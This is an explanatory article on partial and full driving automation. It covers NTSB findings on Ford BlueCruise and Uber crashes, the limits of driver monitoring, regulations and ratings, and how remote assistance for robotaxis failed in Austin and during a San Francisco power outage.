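Throughout the last five seconds before the crash, the monitoring system registered the driver's gaze as on the windscreen. A still image shows her facing forward but holding what looks like a phone between her eyes and the road. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, so the NTSB concluded only that phone use was likely. The system had classified both Ford drivers as attentive, although one was mostly looking away from the road and the other was probably looking at the object in her hand.

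The Philadelphia driver had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, compared with Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08, and thought that cannabis might have worsened her impairment. Ford had not designed its monitoring system to detect impairment.

Speeding left her less time to react. The road layout let her see the Elantra for about five seconds at 71 mph, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit, though the Genesis may have blocked part of her view. BlueCruise did not restrict the car's speed specifically for work zones. An optional function could adapt the cruising speed to the limit, but drivers could set it to go up to 20 mph over. The car's map still listed the old limit of 55 mph, so even this function might have allowed 72 mph if the camera had missed the signs for the lower limit.

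### Why cars may not brake for stationary vehicles

Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects, but it also picks up bridges, signs and barriers. From a car travelling at 75 mph, a stopped Honda and an overpass both seem to approach at 75 mph. According to the NTSB, manufacturers may therefore delay or refuse emergency braking when only the radar has detected a stationary object. They want the camera to confirm the object first, which is harder at night.

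Higher speed makes the decision harder because the software must identify the stopped car from farther away, where the sensors are less reliable. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and about 80 metres, almost three times as far, from 75 mph.

Two Ford systems handled this problem differently. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control did not respond to vehicles that were already stationary when the sensors first detected them, but it could respond to a car that braked to a halt while the sensors were tracking it. Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off for vehicles, but it needed the highest confidence level, 5 out of 5, and in Philadelphia confidence in the Elantra never rose above 0.

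Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these emergency braking systems to respond to a stationary vehicle in such conditions. The car's good test results were consistent with this because, when Ford built these cars, the US government's emergency braking test with a stopped vehicle went up to only 25 mph, and the European one to about 50 mph.

A new US standard, which most vehicles must meet by September 2029, will require more. Cars will have to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, and at least begin emergency braking at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if a car that can just stop from 62 mph were traveling at 74 mph and began braking at the same distance, it would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. According to one study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash is about 76% for an impact at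 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

### Why the backup can fail at the same time

Suppose that the software misses one stopped car in 1,000 and the driver misses one in 100. If these failures were independent, both would miss the same car once in 100,000 encounters. But suppose the software fails mostly at night on fast, empty roads, where the driver doesn't expect a stopped car and misses one in five. Both would then miss the same car about once in 5,000 encounters, roughly 20 times as often. These numbers are invented, but the conditions resemble those in San Antonio.

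Laboratory research cited by the NTSB supports the idea that people are more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. People could often detect a hazard from less than half a second of video when half of the driving scenes contained one. But when only 1% did, people who saw the scenes briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. A driver who glances up from a screen on an empty road also sees the scene briefly and has little reason to expect a hazard.

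Some of the protections in these cars also depended on each other, and several relied on the driver as the backup. Uber could accept a one-second delay because the safety driver was supposed to intervene, but the company rarely checked whether she was watching. Ford could limit braking for stationary vehicles because a driver was supposed to respond, but its monitoring system counted very brief glances as attention.

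### Is the pattern wider?

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which the agency closed in April 2024, suggests that the pattern is not limited to Uber and Ford. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault, which left 467.

In 211 of these crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering assistance. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for five seconds or more before impact.

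Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the system's checks on drivers. When NHTSA closed the main investigation, it opened another into whether that remedy was adequate.

NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which still required a driver to supervise. In October 2024, it opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or other poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. These crashes resemble the BlueCruise crashes because poor visibility can hinder both the cameras and the driver. A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerned traffic violations such as running red lights. Opening an investigation does not establish that a defect exists.

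In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes involving Avride's automated cars. A human monitor was present in all 16, so having a trained person in the car does not always prevent a crash. The monitors may still have been effective, because if every Avride car carried one, every Avride crash would involve one, even if monitors had prevented hundreds of others.

### Whose error is "human error"?

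In testimony to the US Senate on the Tempe crash, the NTSB said that the large majority of road deaths could be directly linked to human error. Developers often use this to argue for automation, but when a system needs a human supervisor, both the supervisor and the system's designers can still make errors.

There is a good case for blaming the drivers. The Tempe safety driver was watching a television show when she was paid to watch the road. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, and the San Antonio driver had received two alerts in the half-minute before the crash. Ford told drivers in its manual that they were responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. In both Ford crashes, other motorists avoided the same stationary cars, although one of them, the driver of a Genesis, then lost control and hit a barrier. If drivers could ignore these duties without consequences,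 some would take more risks.

There is also a good case against the designs. Uber knew its test software would fail, but it removed a second person and a factory braking system that might have compensated. Ford knew its cars might not respond at high speed to stationary vehicles, but it allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Decades of research had already shown that people struggle to monitor automation that usually works. A company that relies on people to do this should expect some to fail, and it can change its design more easily than the behavior of every driver.

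The counterfactual test that engineers use on software can show that one change would have helped, but this does not make other changes irrelevant. In Tempe, an attentive safety driver would probably have prevented the death or reduced the impact. Software that kept Herzberg's tracking history might have done the same on its own, and so might Volvo's emergency braking.

The NTSB named the human operator's failure as the probable cause in all three crashes and listed most of the design and company failures as contributing factors. In Tempe, these included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture, as well as Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing. In San Antonio, one was the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda. In Philadelphia, the NTSB cited Ford for poorly integrating its speed management with BlueCruise,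 but did not list the car's failure to brake as a contributing factor.

This ranking can make the driver seem more to blame than the NTSB intends. Under its own rules, the agency does not assign fault or legal liability, and most of its recommendations after the Ford crashes were for regulators and Ford. According to the NTSB, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said manufacturers and federal regulators must ensure these systems are designed and monitored safely.

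In 2019, a county attorney in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The civil jury in the Benavides case could split responsibility by percentage and assigned a third of it to Tesla. The cases involved different legal questions, so their outcomes don't establish a common view of how much a driver or a manufacturer is to blame.

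### What crash cases leave out

Suppose that 1,000 drivers using BlueCruise come up behind a stationary car that the system does not detect. If 998 of them change lanes and the other two are looking at their screens and crash, investigators will find an inattentive driver in every crash. They could easily conclude that drivers are very bad at supervising the system, even though 99.8% of them intervened successfully.

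Successful interventions by drivers rarely leave a detailed public record. The driver monitoring module in these Fords saved data only after certain events, such as a crash or sudden braking, so it would not save data from a smooth lane change. Even when Ford receives data on ordinary driving, outsiders do not. Crash investigations can therefore show how failures combine, but not how often drivers prevent similar crashes.

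The cases also don't show what would have happened without automation. The impaired driver in Philadelphia might have crashed even while steering by hand, or BlueCruise might have made her more willing to look at a phone. Comparing crash rates is a better way to study this question. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars, which found that those with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the study doesn't show how newer hands-free systems affect crash rates.

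## Which designs help a driver to intervene?

The Fords in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes had cameras to detect inattentive drivers, but the software classified both drivers as attentive in the last seconds before impact. Carmakers can make this check stricter or design the car to rely less on it, for example by sharing the steering with the driver or limiting the speed.

### What can the sensors tell?

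A torque sensor measures the twisting force on the steering wheel. If it measures none for a while, the software infers that the driver has let go. In the hands-on mode of Ford's system, a visual alert appears after 15 seconds without torque, according to the NTSB. This check is weak, because a hand resting lightly on the wheel may produce no measurable torque, and a driver gripping the wheel may be reading a phone. Before the fatal Williston crash in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. Downes describes this as 25 seconds with hands on the wheel, but a torque sensor can't establish how long the driver's hands were there.

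A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence of attention. The software estimates where the driver's head is pointing and, if the eyes are visible, where they are looking. Ford divides the driver's surroundings into zones, such as the windscreen, the side windows, the central screen and the footwells, and counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking towards the windscreen.

A camera facing the driver shows the direction of the driver's gaze, but not what the driver is looking at. To test Ford's system, NTSB investigators seated a man in a similar Mach-E, in the same position as the Philadelphia driver, and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The software consistently classified his gaze as on the windscreen. The camera is mounted on the steering column and faces the driver, so it could not see an object between the top of the wheel and the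 windscreen.

Drivers can also look at a hazard and not act. *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a study by the engineering company fka, commissioned by the German carmakers' association VDA, cites an experiment by Victor and colleagues in which 28% of drivers crashed with their eyes on the object they hit. Reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes. Some of these drivers may have seen the object but expected the car to deal with it, and an eye tracker would not detect that expectation.

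Another gap is in detecting drowsiness. Ford has a separate function that detects it from variations in steering, but this works only while the driver is steering by hand, so it can't help when the automation steers and the driver has least to do.

### From a long glance to a stop

Suppose a driver using partial automation at 100 km/h lets go of the wheel and looks down at a phone. The main international rule for such systems, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires the car to prompt the driver to look at the road within five seconds. At that speed, the car travels 139 metres in five seconds. The prompt must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or something similar, unless the car can confirm that the driver has seen the visual signal.

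The car must also prompt the driver to hold the wheel within five seconds, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver's hands stay off the wheel, the car must give a warning by sound or vibration within ten seconds of that prompt. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop safely by itself, which is a difficult manoeuvre.

Ford's sequence is similar. After five seconds, the driver gets a visual alert and a chime. A driver who is looking at the instrument panel gets the visual alert first and the chime three seconds later. Continuous sound and vibration follow, and then the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a stop if it can't detect the lane markings.

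Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets stricter limits, which are a condition for its top ratings but not a legal requirement. The table compares them with the original text of Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, and with the Ford system in the two crashes. The Euro NCAP figures come from the NTSB's summary of the programme's protocols.

| | Continuous look away before a warning | Repeated short glances away | Look at the road that resets the timer |
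|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Mach-E (2022) | 5 seconds | Not counted | 0.2 seconds |
| UN Regulation 171 (2024 text) | 5 seconds at most | The maker must address them, but the rule gives no figure | At least 0.2 seconds |
| Euro NCAP | 3 seconds | 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds | 2 seconds |

Ford's reset time, which the NTSB criticised, equals the UN minimum. The UN rule also requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances, for example by making the driver look at the road for longer, but Ford's system did not do this.

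The San Antonio crash shows why the last two columns matter more than the first. In the final five seconds, the driver never looked away for more than 1.6 seconds at a time, so a three-second limit would have produced no more warnings than a five-second one. But the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit of ten seconds.

Even so, the Euro NCAP rule might not have helped. If the driver never looked at the road for two full seconds after the first of his two alerts, the count would have reached ten around the second alert, eight seconds before the crash. If he looked up for two seconds after the second alert, the count would have restarted and reached only about four by the impact. The available records don't show which happened.

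In one of fka's driving-simulator experiments, some drivers got their first warning after three seconds and others after five, and the researchers found no difference in how dangerous the situations became. They did not test a limit on accumulated glances. The case for that limit rests on crashes like the one in San Antonio and on research cited by the NTSB, which suggests that the pattern of glances over time indicates disengagement more accurately than the length of a single glance.

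### Nuisance warnings and privacy

Stricter limits also mean more warnings, and even a fairly rare error can make most of them false. Suppose, as an invented example, that once every two hours the camera system wrongly classifies an attentive driver as looking away, and that the driver is dangerously inattentive once every 20 hours. Ten out of 11 warnings would then be false, and the driver would soon learn to ignore them.

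Correct warnings can be annoying too. In a study the NTSB cites, drivers using automation that requires hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. The NTSB does not say how many drivers had let go and how many were holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect.

fka found that gaze monitoring produced more warnings than hand monitoring. Drivers usually complied quickly, and the warnings interrupted whatever else they were doing. But the warnings also seemed to make drivers switch their gaze more often between the other task and the road. If a 0.2-second glance resets the timer, a driver can satisfy the system this way without seeing much. Some drivers also defeat monitoring deliberately, and frequent warnings give them a reason to.

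A camera pointed at the driver's face also raises privacy concerns. Ford's monitoring module stores little data, and in San Antonio it saved only six seconds of gaze data and one image of the driver. This limits intrusion, but it left investigators without the longer glance history they needed.

Ford's data programmes collect much more. One records the car's location, speed and eyes-off-road alerts every second while the car is on an approved highway, and sends this data to Ford. Drivers must agree to share data before they first use BlueCruise, but owners can opt out later and keep the feature. Ford removes identifying details when it analyses the data, but can still link a data set to a particular car for an investigation.

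### Showing what the car has detected

A display can show the vehicles that the software has detected and its confidence level for each one. If a stopped car is visible through the windscreen but missing from the display, the driver has a reason to brake. This could help drivers notice some failures that trigger no warning.

The Macquarie University researchers who found in a simulator study that drivers react more slowly with automation also reviewed earlier research on what drivers understand about these systems. Downes reports that they favour displays that continuously and clearly show the system's status and limits. The university's announcement doesn't include how much such displays improve take-overs, so it supports the general idea but not any particular design.

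The driver has to look away from the road to compare the display with it, and Regulation 171 treats the instrument panel as somewhere a driver should not look for long. The information may also come too late. In Philadelphia, the software detected the stationary Elantra so late that even a perfect display would not have given the driver time to act.

### Announcing the system's limits

Regulation 171 requires a car to warn the driver when its system reaches a limit and when it detects an approaching one. In the fka simulator studies, these warnings came about two to four seconds before the limit, and drivers generally responded whether or not their hands were on the wheel. When the limit was foreseeable, such as roadworks, drivers often took hold of the wheel in advance. They could not do this when a car ahead suddenly swerved away and revealed an obstacle.

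Some drivers misunderstood the requests, and a few had collisions or near misses as a result. Cars that switch between hands-on and hands-free modes can add to the confusion because the two modes feel similar. Participants suggested that the car should show each change of mode prominently and state what the driver now has to do.

Announcements may also correct what people expect of their cars. In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving. The owner's manual is unlikely to correct these expectations, because most US users in fka's survey either had not consulted it or did not know of any situation in which they should not use the system.

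But drivers who know what to expect from the system can still stop watching the road. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in the two Ford crashes or in the partial-automation crashes it had investigated earlier.

### Sharing the steering

In many cars, the automation holds the centre of the lane so precisely that the driver has nothing to do. It also resists or switches off when the driver turns the wheel. With shared steering, the driver can make small corrections while the system stays on. If the carmaker reduces the force needed to make these corrections, the car also follows the lane less exactly. The driver can feel this and has a reason to keep steering.

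The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) that found this kind of steering improves driver engagement. However, the car wanders slightly within its lane, so some buyers will see it as a worse product. The design also works only if the driver is holding the wheel. BlueCruise allows small steering corrections, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting only her forearms on it.

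Regulation 171 permits minor corrections of this kind but does not require carmakers to encourage them. It caps the force a driver needs to override the steering at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms.

### Suitable roads, lower speeds and working brakes

The NTSB considers Ford's restriction of hands-free driving to approved highways a safety benefit because it does not depend on drivers following instructions. But both crashes happened on approved roads, and drivers can use the hands-required mode on most roads with suitable lane markings.

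In a work zone, BlueCruise usually switches off if lanes close or become too narrow, but a lower speed limit alone does not affect it. The optional speed-limit function was probably off in Philadelphia, but even with it on, the driver could have set the car to 65 mph in the 45 mph zone. A car braking hard needs about twice as much distance to stop from 65 mph as from 45 mph.

The hands-required mode works at up to 113 mph (182 km/h), a limit the NTSB calls clearly excessive. The new US standard will require cars to avoid a stationary vehicle only at far lower speeds.

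Regulation 171 is stricter about speed. The system may not assist above the country's highest speed limit, and drivers may not set it to always exceed the detected limit by a fixed amount. When the limit drops below the system's current maximum speed, the system must lower that maximum, although the manufacturer may let the driver reject the change. These rules depend on the car reading speed limit signs correctly.

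Ford also lets drivers use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off, although the braking turns back on the next time the car starts. The UN rule allows the automation to become active only if the car's other required safety systems are working. Keeping emergency braking on would not have changed either Ford crash, because it was already on and did not respond. The argument for keeping it on is that a driver who relies on automation may need this backup more than one who is steering.

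### Does hands-free driving make things worse?

Critics of hands-free systems argue that taking the hands off the wheel removes one of the driver's last physical links with the car and makes the driver's mind more likely to wander. Drivers also need time to move their hands back to the wheel. In earlier studies reviewed by fka, this took about 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 8 metres. In several of those studies, drivers also controlled the car less well after taking over. But the cars in those studies had no gaze monitoring suited to hands-free driving.

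fka and its university partners added it. In four simulator studies and a road test around Munich, they compared hands-free systems that monitored gaze with hands-on systems that monitored the hands. They found no systematic difference in how soon drivers intervened. The table shows how often drivers collided in the simulator.

| Situation | Hands on, hands monitored | Hands-free, gaze monitored |
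|---|---|---|
| Roadworks or the end of a lane | 5 of 116 | 2 of 133 |
| Car ahead swerves away and reveals an obstacle | 1 of 60 | 5 of 97 |
| Car drifts out of its lane | 0 of 77 | 1 of 74 |

Overall, drivers collided in 2.4% of these situations with hands-on systems and 2.6% with hands-free ones. But in the second row, the situation most like the Philadelphia crash, the hands-free rate was about three times as high. This may be a problem that is not visible in the totals, though five collisions against one are too few to establish a difference or rule one out.

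The first row is less serious than it looks, because six of its seven collisions involved no impact. They come from one study in which the simulated car braked by itself if the driver failed to respond, and the researchers counted those cases as collisions.

The bigger weakness is that only the hands-free drivers had gaze monitoring, so the researchers changed two things at once. The result suggests that gaze monitoring can make up for having hands off the wheel. It doesn't show that hands-free driving is as safe as driving with hands on the wheel and gaze monitoring, the combination that the original Regulation 171 required. Some drivers with hands-on systems also let go of the wheel, which would reduce any difference between the groups.

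fka acknowledges that its studies could not measure long-term effects on misuse. This matters because some of the IIHS volunteers in Boston became more distracted only after two weeks. The carmakers who paid for the study also had an interest in the answer, since Germany did not allow hands-free systems at the time, although the report does publish results that count against them.

A hands-free system with good gaze monitoring is probably no worse than a hands-on system that checks only the steering wheel. This study does not show whether carmakers should drop the hands-on requirement when they could use both checks.

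### What do regulators require?

The UN rules are moving towards more hands-free driving. Amendments to Regulation 171 became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). In June 2026, the countries that apply the UN rules adopted further amendments (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The proposal for these strengthens driver monitoring and covers manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, both away from highways and while the driver is not required to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the June amendments could not become binding before December 2026.

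GlobalAutoRegs reports that a separate draft would let cars on "highway-like" roads stop asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at speeds up to 130 km/h. A version from May 2026 defines these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic, and no junctions or crossings at road level.

At a meeting in January 2026, Norway welcomed the better monitoring but warned that the hands-free extensions might bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. The representative of China, which was still developing its own national standard, asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group drafting the changes did not answer the question but said that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies.

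The European Union also requires cars to warn distracted drivers, whether or not any automation is on. The rule has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new vehicles since July 2026.

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring and no federal guidelines for designing partial automation. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring that warns drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and repeats alerts soon enough to keep glances away short. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter speed tolerances that account for traffic and road complexity. It also asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines, including maximum speeds that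 match what the whole system can handle.

The letters requested replies within 90 days, by mid-July. NHTSA had already told the NTSB in 2025 that it had the expertise to write a monitoring standard alone, after SAE International showed little interest in helping. NHTSA presented early research that November. It has also missed a legal deadline for requiring technology that detects drunk drivers. Such technology might have made a difference in Philadelphia.

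Without federal rules, US buyers have to rely on private ratings. The IIHS has rated partial automation since 2024. It tests how accurately a car tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether the car detects an object held like a phone, and how hard the monitoring is to defeat. Consumer Reports began its ratings in 2023, and the two organizations have sometimes rated the same vehicle differently.

Both organisations rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, according to the NTSB. These ratings are relative, so even the best system may accept a 0.2-second glance as attention. Neither organisation tests how adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary car. Euro NCAP has assessed cruise control since 2024, and its current protocol includes approaches to a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h.

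## What happens when no driver is on board?

None of those designs helps when there is no driver. A Level 4 vehicle has to handle its own failures, with at most some help from a remote human.

### From a fault to a safe stop

Suppose a driverless van is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway when its lidar fails. The software first has to detect the fault. This is easy if the lidar stops sending data, but a faulty lidar can also keep sending plausible but wrong distances. The software can catch this by comparing the lidar with the radar and the cameras. With only two sensors, a disagreement would reveal a fault but not which sensor had it.

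The van then switches to its backups. A second computer can take over from a frozen one, and a second brake circuit can stop the van if the first loses pressure. Backups work only if they don't share the fault. Spare hardware protects against a broken chip, but two computers running the same badly trained detection network will both miss the same unlit car.

Without its lidar, the van may still be able to drive in a reduced mode. Suppose the remaining sensors can reliably detect a stopped car no more than 40 metres ahead. If the software takes half a second to react and the van brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the van needs 78 metres to stop from 100 km/h, but only 40 metres from 69 km/h. It therefore has to slow to 69 km/h or less, and should probably leave the motorway at the next exit.

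If the van can't continue safely even at a lower speed, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist their automated vehicles, and his office published the replies. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a request from a driverless Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that its cars can keep driving after losing contact until they find a suitable place to pull over. These statements are the companies' descriptions of their own designs rather than test results.

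On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. If a car's software doesn't recognise a closure, none of these steps begins.

### When stopping is dangerous

Other cars' software often fails to detect stationary obstacles, such as a van stopped in a motorway lane. Waymo has a tool for moving a car stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained person can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it replied to the senator, but the tool's existence suggests that the company expects some cars to stop short of the shoulder.

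A truck stopped on the shoulder still needs to warn approaching traffic, but a driverless truck has nobody to set out warning triangles. US regulators have granted Level 4 trucks an exemption to use cab-mounted warning beacons instead, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The president of an association of independent truckers criticised this as a relaxation of safety standards.

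On city streets, a stopped car is more likely to cause an obstruction than a high-speed crash. During heavy rain in San Francisco in November 2026, one Waymo car stopped in a flooded crosswalk, and other drivers had to go around it. Another stopped in the middle of a road, and its passenger was told to stay inside. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company then suspended its service in the city.

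Stopping at a rail crossing is worse. That same month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck*, a Waymo car stopped on the trolley tracks at a San Diego station as the barriers came down. With a train approaching, it reversed through a lowered barrier and got clear. A rule never to hit anything would have kept the car on the tracks, which would have been much worse than breaking the barrier. The transit agency is investigating why the car stopped there. Waymo declined to answer questions, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, so it is unclear whether a remote assistant was involved. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transport officials want more control over where such vehicles operate.

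A car that stops where its software finds free space may block an ambulance or fire engine at an emergency scene. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) and *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) both report that robotaxis have disrupted emergency responses.

Pulling over can be dangerous too, as when the Cruise taxi dragged a woman while trying to leave its lane. Waymo's cars also pull over after detecting a collision, even if no person has confirmed the collision. This is safe only if the software can rule out that somebody is trapped under the car.

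### Advice or control?

A remote assistant, unlike a remote driver, only advises the vehicle. When the vehicle needs help, the assistant might tell it whether a road is closed, or whether it may cross a solid line to pass a parked truck. Motional's reply describes a car that stops and sends the assistant a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another path, and the car then checks its surroundings again and doesn't move if an object is in the way.

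Agents can do more than answer questions. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

The distinction between advising a car and controlling it is less clear at low speeds. Tesla's staff can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. The table combines the companies' replies with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delays are one-way signal times.

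| Company | Can a person drive the vehicle remotely? | One-way delay | Working shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | About 7.5 hours of active work |
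| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph shoulder tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | Not disclosed |

The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time, so a remote driver would be steering from outdated video. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the distance is about 1.3 metres.

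In remote assistance, the agent's thinking time matters more than the signal delay. If an agent takes five seconds to read a question, look at the images and answer, the advice is based on a scene that is five seconds old. A car moving at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time, and even if the car is stationary, a pedestrian can step out in front of it. Waymo states that its cars therefore handle collision avoidance themselves and resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers.

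The agent also has less information than a driver would. Cameras have a limited field of view, and their images may lose detail in glare or darkness. The agent can't feel the road or lean forward to see past a van, and didn't see what happened before the request arrived.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, in clear weather. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no dividing barrier. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

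The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by a car behind it. Nobody was hit. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

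The software had correctly stopped the car, but the person meant to make it safer gave an answer that let it continue. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because its cars were passing school buses.

The NTSB has not published what the agent saw, but the error could have come at any stage of situation awareness. The agent may have missed the signals, perhaps because they were small or unclear in the image, or noticed them but misunderstood the scene. Four human drivers had just gone past the bus, which could have suggested that it was about to leave. Thinking about what might happen next, such as a child running across the street, would have given the agent a strong reason to look again before answering.

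A driver in the car would have had more information, having watched the bus slow down and the stop arms swing out. The agent joined partway through and had to answer a yes-or-no question. Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to prepare, whereas Waymo's agents typically spend only seconds on a request. Waymo measures them on both handling time and correctness, which may discourage double-checking, although the NTSB has not reported that this affected what happened in Austin.

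The senator's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, so a licence problem is unlikely to explain an error by an agent in Michigan. A normal delay of 150 milliseconds would not matter much for a stationary car either. Images from several seconds earlier could have misled the agent, but the NTSB has not reported any.

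All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but he argues in his report that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. Their assurance is more convincing when the car can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in it, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. But in Austin the car requested help with a fact it could not determine, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A more cautious design could require a second person to agree with the answer before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus moves again. The drawback would be a short delay if the bus turned out to be parked.

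### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), a car will also occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure, but that these requests spiked. The backlog delayed answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company eventually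 told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road and each needs help from a remote agent once every 25 minutes, which makes 40 requests a minute. If each request takes half a minute to handle, the requests keep 40 × 0.5 = 20 agents busy on average. With 25 agents on duty and requests arriving at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of just over one second.

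Then the power fails, and each car sends requests ten times as often. Answering all 400 requests a minute would take 200 agents, but the 25 on duty can answer only 50. If every car stops until it gets an answer, about 760 of the 1,000 are stopped within five minutes. The queue levels off only because stopped cars send no new requests. By then, 875 cars are waiting or getting help, and each new request takes about 17 minutes to reach an agent.

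These numbers are invented, and the queue would be shorter if cars resolved some requests for help themselves, as real ones can. But the example shows why a team that easily handles an ordinary day can fail in an emergency such as a power cut, when the requests all have the same cause instead of being mostly unrelated.

The company could keep 200 agents on duty every day, but they would be idle 90% of the time. It could also reduce the number of requests. Waymo's fix was to give its cars more information about regional power cuts. The cars then go through some junctions without checking with an agent, which is an improvement only if they handle those junctions well alone. In its reply, Zoox describes monitoring how busy its staff are and taking robotaxis out of service if necessary.

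The backlog may not be the whole explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed, and a bystander can't tell a car that has lost its connection from one waiting its turn in the backlog. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

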